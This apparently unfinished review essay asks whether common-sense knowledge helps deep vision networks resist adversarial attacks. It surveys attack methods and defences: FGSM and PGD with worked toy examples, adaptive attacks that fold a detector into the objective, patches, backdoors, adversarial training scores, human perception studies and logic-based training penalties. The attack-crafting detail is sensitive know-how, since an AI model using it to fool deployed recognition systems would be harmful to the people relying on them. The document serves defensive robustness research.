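# Common-sense reasoning in deep vision networks and robustness to adversarial attack

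## Adversarial inputs to vision networks, and what is meant by common sense

Deep vision networks are programs that learn from labelled pictures to recognise what new pictures show. They sort photographs, match faces and read road signs, and on standard tests of object recognition they do about as well as people. But someone who knows how such a network works can make it give a confident wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, describe an early demonstration in which researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a truck and the network AlexNet labelled it an ostrich. Some proposed remedies add everyday knowledge, such as that trucks have wheels and ostriches have legs, and a way to detect answers that conflict with it. The value of such a remedy depends on what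 the attacker can do and on how well networks already resist attack without it.

### From pixels to labels

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. For ImageNet, the main large benchmark, which has 1,000 categories, networks usually read pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Each picture is therefore 150,528 numbers, which we can take to run from 0 to 1. The classifier passes them through many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function, the activation function, to the results. The last layer produces one score per category, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the most probable category becomes the label. Training sets the weights by shifting each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that is large when the correct label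 gets a low probability. The gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes with each weight, gives that direction.

An object detector has similar layers but a different output. It proposes many rectangles in the picture, gives each a category and a confidence score, and discards the low-confidence ones and near-duplicates, leaving a list of objects and their positions. Many commonsense checks start from such a list, because knowledge about which objects appear together is of little use when only one object has been identified.

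### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong although a person would not. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, gives the usual formal version: the altered image lies within a fixed distance of the original, and the network's answer for it differs from the true label. To find one, the attacker tries to solve

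$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $f$ the network, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the change to the pixels. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Training changes the weights to make the loss small; the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels to make it large. The norm $\|\delta\|$ says how to measure the change. Most work uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change.

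A small example illustrates the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image in a single step. A picture of a cat has four pixels, $x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4)$, and a linear classifier has weights $w = (2, -1, 3, -2)$ and a constant of $-0.8$. Positive scores mean "cat" and negative scores mean "dog". The picture's score is $1.0 - 0.4 + 1.2 - 0.8 - 0.8 = 0.20$, so the classifier labels it correctly. With the standard logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, the gradient with respect to the pixels is about $(-0.90, 0.45, -1.35, 0.90)$. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, about 0.031, lets every pixel change by up to that amount. The attacker does best to change each pixel by the full amount, so only the signs of the gradient matter. The attacker therefore subtracts 8/255 from the first and third pixels and adds it to the second and fourth. This lowers the score by $0.031 \times (2+1+3+2)$,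 about 0.251, to $-0.051$, and the classifier now labels the cat a dog.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step in smaller pieces:

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection returns any value outside the budget to its edge. With $\alpha = 2/255$ the toy score goes from 0.20 to 0.137, 0.075, 0.012 and then $-0.051$, so the label flips at the fourth step. A fifth step would bring the total change in each pixel to 10/255, and the projection would reduce it to 8/255. Taking several steps gains nothing here, because the gradient of a linear classifier has the same signs everywhere. In a deep network the signs vary with the image, so an attacker who recomputes them after each short step finds changes that one long step misses. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial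 Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, start from a random point inside the budget and take 10 such steps to make training images, and 40 for many of their tests.

The budget is a rough stand-in for the condition that a person would still see the right thing. Borji points out that people barely notice a slight rotation, though it is a large change as measured by the norm, while removing a few important edges can alter what people see with only a small change. The stand-in can fail even at the usual budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly one image in ten. Their human study was small, but it suggests that a score near 90% may be the most anyone should expect on that test.

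### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

Most research uses small perturbations spread over the whole image, partly because they are easy to define and score. These attacks assume that the attacker can edit the digital file. An adversarial patch is visible. The attacker fills one region of the image with whatever pattern works best and leaves the rest alone. Borji shows the well-known case of a sticker beside a banana that makes a network label the picture a toaster. Physical changes to objects, such as markings on a traffic sign, are harder to carry out because the attacker does not control the camera and the effect has to survive changes in distance, angle and light. Attackers can also act earlier, by planting malicious examples in the training data. The trained network then has a hidden weakness (a backdoor) that the attacker can trigger later.

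Borji considers backdoors a more practical threat than invisible noise, and doubts that invisibility matters much in general, because nobody monitors each image when a system checks millions of faces. The type of attack matters a good deal for commonsense defences. A patch leaves the surroundings intact, so a checker can compare the false label with them, but a perturbation of the whole image can make the network misread the surroundings too.

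Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients, as in the toy example. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, so they send the model many queries and observe its answers, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the particular defence in use and designs the attack to defeat it.

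A test without adaptive attacks proves little. Suppose that a defence rounds off pixel values before the network reads them. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so standard PGD gets no direction and fails, and the defence looks strong. The adversarial examples are still there, and an attacker who replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation while computing gradients can find them. Or suppose that the defence adds a checker which raises an alarm score $C$ when the detected objects do not belong together. The informed attacker simply puts the checker into the objective,

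$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y) - \lambda\, C(x+\delta)$$

with $\lambda$ setting how much weight to give to staying quiet. A high detection rate against attacks that lack the second term shows how the checker fares against people who did not know it was there.

Tests of published defences support this suspicion. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests submitted networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two refinements of PGD, a search for the smallest change that causes an error, and a black-box random search. In its late 2020 standings, a defence from ICCV 2019 classified 0.28% of images correctly under attack, one from ICLR 2020 classified 0.26% correctly, and a preprint from the same year classified none correctly, although all three were right on about 90% or more of unaltered images.

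AutoAttack is not fully adaptive, since nobody tailors it to each defence. RobustBench calls adaptive evaluations very time-consuming and impossible to standardise, and instead restricts the kinds of model it accepts. A network with a separate reasoning layer may well fall outside those restrictions. In that case a good AutoAttack score is weaker evidence than it would be for a plain network, and the designers need to attack their own system.

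### Adversarial training and the scores to beat

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which puts the attacker inside the training procedure:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the procedure runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights $\theta$, then updates the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. The PGD steps make training slow. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that training a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as training an ordinary one.

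Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is the share under a stated attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard in mid-2026. Models using the method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) hold the top places on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method is applied after adversarial training. It adds a filter before each activation function that replaces internal values close to their training-set average with that average. This removes small fluctuations that carry little information about the label but that an attacker can exploit. The method raised robust accuracy modestly, from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet.

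Wang and colleagues reported a higher ImageNet figure, which is not in the standings Bunzel surveyed. They trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion captioned web images. Training began with small images and weak attacks and ended with a short phase of full-size images and stronger attacks. The table compares these results with those of an ordinary, undefended network. All robust accuracies are for AutoAttack under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

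| Test and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No defence (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0.00% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse (Swin-L) | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Web-scale training (ViT-g/14) | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

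A knowledge-based defence against this kind of attack should therefore be compared with robust accuracies of about 75% on CIFAR-10 and 62 to 71% on ImageNet, rather than with the zero of an undefended network. The standings have moved slowly, and Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Scale alone will probably not close the gap on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take around $10^{30}$ operations.

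Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. The best undefended models reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet, while the leading robust models in Bunzel's survey score 5.9 and 12.2 points lower. Part of that gap comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel matched each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the average loss was 8.5 points. A method that adds knowledge would be an advance if it recovered some of those points at equal robustness.

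Robust accuracy figures hold only for the stated perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracy ranging from 46.95% down to 11.48% for one small adversarially trained design on CIFAR-10, across the noise magnitudes tested. These figures are also almost no guide to robustness against patches, so a patch defence needs its own baseline.

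A high score under attack also does not mean that a network categorizes images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four robust ImageNet networks, the best of which scored 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images. They generated 1,008 pictures that pairs of these networks assigned to different classes, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the pictures built to make a given network disagree with another, its label matched a person's choice 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time. The test is harsh because the search looks for pictures on which at least one network must be wrong. But 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with people only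 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between one person and another.

### Common sense and domain knowledge

In work on vision, "common sense" covers several kinds of everyday fact, and checking each kind requires different information from the perception network. Co-occurrence facts, such as that keyboards appear near monitors and surfboards seldom appear in kitchens, are the simplest and can be checked with a list of detected labels. Part-whole facts, such as that a bicycle has wheels and a cat has ears, require the network to find parts as well as objects. Spatial relations (trains run on tracks, hats sit on heads) require positions. Physical plausibility concerns size, support and solidity. For example, a parked car does not hover, and a cup is not larger than the table under it. These properties are often uncertain from a single photograph. Checking facts about function,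 such as that people sit on chairs and cut with knives, usually requires some view of an action. Checks that need more information rely on more outputs of the perception network, and an attacker can target each of those outputs.

Task-specific domain knowledge differs from common sense in that an ordinary adult would not know most of it without looking it up, and much of it is useless outside the task. Examples include the shape and colour that regulations set for each traffic sign, the plumage that a field guide lists for each bird species, and the classes that a dataset's documentation identifies as kinds of vehicle. The boundary is not sharp, since most drivers could say that a stop sign has eight sides. Mumuni and Mumuni use the term "prior knowledge" for the whole range, from differential equations to what a large pre-trained model has learned from the web. A knowledge graph, which stores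 facts as triples of subject, relation and object, can hold either kind, such as the fact that wheels are parts of cars or, in their example, that Argentina won the World Cup.

The difference matters because many experiments on "knowledge" and robustness use domain knowledge, which is much easier to work with. The rules for a set of traffic signs are few and complete, with almost no exceptions, so a system can treat any violation as a sign of tampering. Everyday facts are open-ended and only usually true, since cars do sometimes end up in swimming pools. Borji lists objects in unfamiliar settings, such as an elephant in a living room, among the things that vision networks miss even without an attacker. A system that strictly enforced common sense would reject the elephant even when the network had found it. A good result with sign regulations shows that reliable extra constraints can help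 a network resist attack, but not whether constraints as loose as common sense would also help.

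## Why common sense might protect a vision network, and why it might not

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a train until a classifier labels it "cat". Someone given only a list of what else the picture contained (doors, a row of windows, tracks under the object) would know the label was wrong, because cats do not have doors or stand on rails. An ordinary classifier has no such list and no rule about cats and doors, so it can't use them to reject the false label. The proposed common-sense defense would give the network both the list and the rules.

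### The case for adding knowledge

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the lack of logical reasoning "may be one main root cause" of the vulnerability of neural networks. For example, a person can recognise a stop sign from its octagonal shape alone, but a standard network cannot reason from that fact. In the CARE system, a main network names the object, and several smaller detectors each check one thing, such as whether the animal is furry. A reasoning layer connects their outputs with rules, such as that pandas are furry. Each rule adds to what an attacker must do. To make a panda pass for a dolphin, the attacker must fool the main network, stop the fur detector from detecting fur, and keep all the other detectors' outputs consistent with a dolphin.

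The rules are also stored outside the part of the system that the attack exploits. A classifier's knowledge of trains is spread over millions of weights, and its effect on the answer depends on the pixels. The rule that trains run on tracks is written down separately, so changing the pixels cannot alter it. The rule does not refer to any norm or budget, so in principle it applies to a patch as much as to faint noise. But the attacker can still change whether the system detects any tracks.

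### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a well-known rival explanation of the root cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. Training rewards any pattern that lowers the loss, so it does not favor ears and a tail over other patterns that predict "cat" equally well.

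The paper defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the attacker has done their worst:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Non-robust features help a network classify new pictures, but an attacker can reverse them with small changes to the pixels. For example, if every cat picture in a collection contained a faint stripe pattern that shifted pixels by 2/255, and every dog picture contained the same pattern reversed, a network that learned the stripes would do well on new pictures from that collection. An attacker could turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern by changing pixels by 4/255, half the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10.

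To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training picture until an ordinary network gave it a different, randomly chosen label, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture labelled "truck" might still look like a frog. A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures, where guessing would get 10%. In a second version, they altered all pictures of one class towards the same wrong label, so everything a person could see in the training set pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right, against 95.3% for one trained on the normal data. The second result is more convincing because the perturbations in the first version might have added a few visible features of the new class. In the second, relying on visible features would have lowered the network's accuracy, so it must have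 learned from something else.

On this account, a network that labels an altered frog as a truck is responding to a pattern that does go with trucks in the training data, so the error doesn't come from failing to know that trucks have wheels. A wheel detector might provide evidence against the label, but it also learns from photographs and may rely on faint patterns that accompany wheels. Knowledge could still help if it changed what the network learns. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that training must explicitly include human priors (built-in assumptions about which features matter) to produce models that are both robust and interpretable. That favours designs that use knowledge during training over those that only check the network's labels afterwards.

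The account is incomplete, as its authors acknowledge in a footnote. Other researchers have produced adversarial examples that carry no information a new network could learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. Extra detectors should be more useful against these bugs, since a network with different weights is less likely to have the same blind spot.

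### How much each extra detector is worth

Suppose an attack fools each of five detectors on half of all images. If the detectors fail independently, all five fail together on $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of images. If any perturbation that fools one detector fools them all, all five fail on 50% of images, and four of the detectors add no protection. Even a little dependence makes joint failure much more common. If the detectors either all fail or all hold on one image in five, and behave independently on the rest, all five fail on $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.031$, or 12.5%, of images, four times the rate under independence.

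This count also assumes that the attacker has to fool all five detectors. If the reasoning layer takes a majority vote, fooling three is enough. When each detector fails independently 50% of the time, that happens half the time, so five detectors protect no better than one. A stricter layer could raise an alarm whenever any detector disagrees, but detectors also make mistakes on unaltered images. If each is right on 95% of those images and their mistakes are independent, all five are right on only 77%.

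A more serious problem with multiplying the five detectors' failure rates is that it treats failure as a matter of chance. A white-box attacker can add up the losses of all five detectors and search for one perturbation that raises the total. If each detector fails 50% of the time, all five could fail together anywhere from 0 to 50% of the time, and only a joint attack can show where in that range a system falls. For undefended networks, even the 50% figure is too low, because a white-box attack fools them nearly every time, so the product for five detectors is also close to 100%.

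Adversarial examples made against one network often fool others, which researchers call transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their second set of mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from this set were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. This is what one would expect if networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Detectors for doors, wheels and fur would probably fail together less often than five copies of the same classifier, because they detect different things.

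Work on ensembles, which combine several networks without any rules, gives some support to the idea that extra detectors make an attack harder even without commonsense knowledge. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, note that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. But they found benefits over ordinary ensembles in a design that gives each class a code of several bits and has different members predict different bits, so that the members learn different ways of dividing up the classes. *Multi-attacks* (2023) tested ensembles of up to ten small CIFAR-10 networks by searching for a single perturbation that would fool the combined answer on as many of 128 images as possible. The larger the ensemble, the fewer images the perturbation could fool. A fair test of a commonsense defence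 would therefore compare it with the same detectors without the rules.

### Errors that rules cannot catch

Even with independent detectors, an attacker could fool the reasoning layer, because it receives only the labels, scores and perhaps positions that the perception network outputs. If an attacker can make the output for a train match the output for a real cat on a sofa, the layer must give the same answer to both, whatever rules it contains. The attacker seldom needs an exact match, because the output only has to pass the rules the system applies.

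Many false labels break no everyday rule. ImageNet's categories include many dog breeds, all of which have fur and four legs and turn up in gardens, so rules about parts and places cannot distinguish a Labrador from a Chesapeake Bay retriever. The same problem is more serious with road signs. A rule about shapes would catch a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, since speed-limit signs in Europe are round, but it would miss a limit of 30 labelled as 80. Both of those signs are round, have a red border and stand on the same kind of post. Common sense rules out absurd errors, which are not always the harmful ones. If any mistake will do, an attacker who knows the rules can pick a plausible label. The rules restrict the attacker more when only one particular label is useful and that label does not fit the surroundings.

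Real scenes can also be odd, like the elephant in the living room. Suppose that 2% of ordinary photographs break some rule in the system and that attackers have altered one photograph in 10,000. A checker that caught every attack would still raise about 200 false alarms for each attack it caught. Loosening the rules reduces the false alarms but gives the attacker more labels to choose from.

### Whether people resist attack by reasoning

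Human vision is the best evidence that a robust recogniser is possible. The argument for common sense depends on the assumption that people are robust at least partly because of what they know. One way to examine this assumption is to test how well people recognise things when they have no time to think.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each. Ten flashes of a high-contrast pattern followed each picture to cut short further processing, and the person then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The researchers had made the perturbations against ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbation budget was 32/255. People could notice changes of that size,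 but with unlimited time they generally still saw the original object. As a control, some pictures carried the same perturbation upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but broke its match with the picture. If the perturbations only degraded the image, both versions should have reduced accuracy about equally.

Most participants did worse on the adversarial pictures than on either comparison:

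| Choice | Participants | Did worse than on clean pictures | Did worse than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another condition, both labels were wrong. For example, people saw an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and had to choose between cat and dog. They chose the attacker's label more often than chance, but the bias was significant only for quick answers.

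The effect was real but small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, in which the adversarial pictures produced 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than the flipped control. The 2018 attacks succeeded 57 to 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to make them. The comparison somewhat overstates people's resistance, because an attack built on networks should transfer more easily to another network than to a brain. Still, people resisted most of the attack after only a glimpse, which left little time for common-sense reasoning about which parts an object should have.

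Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations of why the perturbations stop working when people have more time. Feedback from later to earlier stages of the visual system, or connections within a stage, may make people more robust. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that nobody can build without access to the brain's equivalent of weights and gradients. Even if feedback does help, it could do so by carrying common-sense knowledge, such as that a station is a likely place for trains, or by something much simpler, like joining broken edges into an outline. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Borji thinks feedback may be the most important thing missing from current networks, yet he credits human robustness mainly to shape, edges and other features that small perturbations hardly disturb. He is also wary of the 2018 result, since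 the perturbations were visible and other kinds of distortion, such as blur, might account for some of the errors.

Veerabadran and colleagues answered part of this objection by using smaller perturbations and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named object. In one experiment, with 389 people, the picture showed neither of the objects it was altered to resemble. For example, one version of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". With a budget of 2/255, people picked the version that the attack predicted 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations matched the attack's prediction 85.3% of the time. So people seem to respond to some of the faint patterns that networks rely on, but give them very little weight.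 When participants had to classify a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16/255.

The paper suggests several reasons for the gap: people learn from richer experience than a set of photographs, use vision for many purposes besides naming things, represent objects and depth explicitly, and have feedback connections. It does not list reasoning with rules, although many commonsense rules would need a representation of separate objects.

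Researchers dispute how much people and networks agree about adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess which label a machine would give, even for images that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. Guessing a machine's label is a different task from naming what one sees, so neither result does much to explain why people get the right answer. Together, the human experiments are consistent with knowledge playing a part, but they provide no evidence that it is the main reason.

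### Gains from changing perception alone

If early vision accounts for much of human robustness, making a network's early layers more like the brain's should make the network more robust without any rules. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They built VOneNet by replacing the first layers of standard ImageNet networks with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The model applies filters that respond to edges and stripes of particular widths and directions, with settings drawn from measurements of monkey neurons. It then adds random noise that grows with the strength of each response, much as the activity of real neurons varies from one viewing to the next. The remaining layers learn in the usual way.

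Averaged over several white-box attacks, accuracy rose from 16.4% for the ordinary network to 51.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.7%. An adversarially trained network scored 52.3% under the same attacks but only 62.4% on clean images. The noise mattered most, and removing it lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points. However, these attacks were weak, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, a sixteenth and a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

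Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, attached the same front end to a small network and tested it on CIFAR-10 at the full 8/255. It scored 9.47% under PGD, about what guessing would give, while an adversarially trained network scored 31.49%. Under AutoAttack, the network with the front end scored slightly higher than the adversarially trained one, 27.57% against 26.18%. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so the front end's higher score under it probably means that the random noise disrupted the attack, and the PGD figure is the safer one to use. Su and Kempe also replaced the monkey-based filters with standard mathematical ones (wavelets) and plain random noise. This version scored 24.84% under PGD, though it classified only 46% of unaltered pictures correctly. Any protection the front end gives does not seem to depend on copying the brain closely.

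Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took inspiration from eye movements, which keep shifting the image on the retina and show the same object at different sharpness. Their network receives each CIFAR picture at four resolutions at once (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across), all with random noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour. They had also noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, its middle layers still respond mostly as they would to a dog. So they took predictions from several layers and combined them by a rule called CrossMax, which stops any one layer or class from dominating and then takes, for each class, a middle or lower-ranked score instead of the highest. They reported that, without adversarial training, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar test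 with 100 categories.

Later tests cut these figures sharply. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the published code and attacked it on 100 test images at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 results show how much depends on the attack:

| Attack on the multi-scale network | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
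| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Same, but built on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| Same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, the best attacks cut robust accuracy from 47.9% to under 14%. CrossMax was hiding useful gradients from the attacker more than it was removing adversarial examples. The first version of this evaluation had a serious bug that let perturbations far exceed the allowed budget. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, documented the error and maintained that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" under attacks that stay within the budget. The figures in the table come from the corrected version and do not cover the strongest networks in the original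 paper, which had not been released.

The middle layers illustrate the independence count in practice. They seemed to fail separately from the final layer only because the attack had targeted the final answer alone. When the attacker targeted the average of all the layers, most of the protection disappeared. Detectors for doors and tracks could look independent for the same reason. Another point in the multi-scale network's favour was that changes optimised against it often looked to a person like the target object, as they tend to with robust networks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that arguments from human vision or interpretability can help to build intuition for a defence but are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". That caution applies to the argument from the cat with doors, which is also based on how people see.

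## How knowledge and reasoning are joined to a vision network

A designer can add a rule, such as that cats do not have doors, to a vision network during training, among the features the network computes, or after the network has produced its labels. The choice matters for security because some designs use the rule only during training. The finished system then does not contain the rule, so the rule can help it resist an attack only through what the network learned during training.

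### Sources of everyday knowledge

ConceptNet is a public knowledge graph of everyday facts, such as that cats are animals. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision*, a 2026 survey by Mahmud, Barua and colleagues, illustrates its use with a picture of a cat sitting next to a half-full bowl. A detector finds a cat, a bowl and a white liquid. The system uses these labels to retrieve the facts that cats drink milk and that bowls hold liquids, and concludes that the cat is drinking milk. The conclusion is plausible, but the cat is only sitting there and the liquid could be something else. A fact from ConceptNet makes an interpretation more or less likely but doesn't show that it is true of a particular picture. Some entries are stereotypes, such as that doctors are male.

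Visual Genome is a collection of photographs in which people have marked the objects and described the relations between them. Researchers use it to train networks that produce scene graphs, which describe an image as objects (nodes) and the relations between them (edges), for example "girl, kicking, ball". The annotations are incomplete, so a relation such as "train on tracks" may be missing only because nobody recorded it.

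Designers can also extract rules from data automatically. If 950 of 1,000 training pictures with a train also show tracks, a program can record that trains appear with tracks 95% of the time. *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2017) describes systems that took such regularities from photo captions on Flickr. It also describes systems that use a language model to guess relations absent from the training data, which can produce nonsense such as a man eating a chair. The paper's own system uses general rules such as "every cat has a tail". Rules written by hand are easy to inspect, but someone has to write each one and think of the exceptions.

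### Penalties for breaking a rule during training

The simplest way to use a rule is to add a term to the training loss that grows when the network's outputs break it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define this term for a rule $\alpha$ and a list of output probabilities $p$ as

$$L^s(\alpha,p)\ \propto\ -\log \sum_{x\models\alpha}\ \prod_{i:\,x_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,x_i=0}(1-p_i)$$

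The sum covers every combination of true and false outputs that satisfies the rule. It equals the probability that the rule would hold if we drew each output independently.

Only a train without tracks breaks the rule "if there is a train, there are tracks". If the network gives "train" a probability of 0.9 and "tracks" 0.2, that combination has probability $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.28, and the penalty is $-\log 0.28$, about 1.27. Raising "tracks" to 0.8 would cut the penalty to 0.20, but lowering "train" to 0.1 would cut it to 0.08. The penalty is lower when the outputs agree with each other, whether or not they are right, so the network still needs labelled pictures to learn which output to change.

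Xu and colleagues trained a network with a penalty for breaking the rule that each picture belongs to exactly one class. The penalty also applies to unlabelled pictures, so it helped most when labels were scarce. On a set of clothing pictures with 100 labels, it raised accuracy from 69.45% to 86.74%. With all the labels, accuracy hardly changed (89.87% without the penalty and 89.81% with it), because a network that fits its labelled data already satisfies the rule there and the penalty is almost zero. A commonsense rule that every training picture satisfies would probably have the same problem. The network would learn to satisfy it on ordinary pictures and get little further guidance about altered ones.

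A harder task shows that a penalty controls the outputs only loosely. The network had to mark the shortest route through a small grid, and the rule required the marked edges to form a valid route. The penalty raised the share of valid routes from 6.99% to 69.89%, and the share of fully correct ones from 5.62% to 28.51%. About three in ten outputs still broke the rule, even without an attacker. The trained network does not check the rule at test time, so an attacker only has to defeat the network itself.

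Logic Tensor Networks, which Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) introduced in *Logic Tensor Networks*, can express richer rules about objects and their relations. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. In the version for images by Donadello and colleagues, an object detector supplies class scores and coordinates for each box it finds. Learned functions turn these numbers into degrees of truth for statements such as "this box contains a cat" and "this box is part of that one". If $a$ is the truth of "this is a cat" and $b$ the truth of "it has a tail", one common definition gives the rule "if it is a cat, it has a tail" a truth of

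$$\min(1,\;1-a+b)$$

For a cat with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.8$, the rule has a truth of 0.9. For a tailless cat with $a=0.95$ and $b=0.15$, it has a truth of 0.2, and for a dog with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$, it is fully true. Donadello and colleagues average these values, which gives "every cat has a tail" a truth of 0.7 here. Averaging allows for exceptions, whereas taking the lowest value would make the rule almost false because of one animal. Training then adjusts the functions to make the rules and the labelled examples as true as possible together.

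Fuzzy logic can give different degrees of truth to two ways of writing the same rule, a drawback that semantic loss avoids. The 2017 paper defines the truth of "A or B" as $\min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the degrees of truth of A and B. So if A is half true, "A or A" is fully true, although it means the same as A. When Xu and colleagues tried fuzzy versions of their one-class rule for comparison, one version always had the value 1, so the network could learn nothing from it.

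Donadello and colleagues report that their rules improved on Fast R-CNN, a standard detector, in classifying objects and parts in photographs. The rules also made learning less sensitive to wrong labels in the training data, which is a different problem from resisting images altered after training. At test time, the system can classify each box with the learned functions without evaluating the rules. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that can also calculate how true a formula is for given data, which would let a designer check the rules on each new picture.

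### Knowledge-graph information among the features

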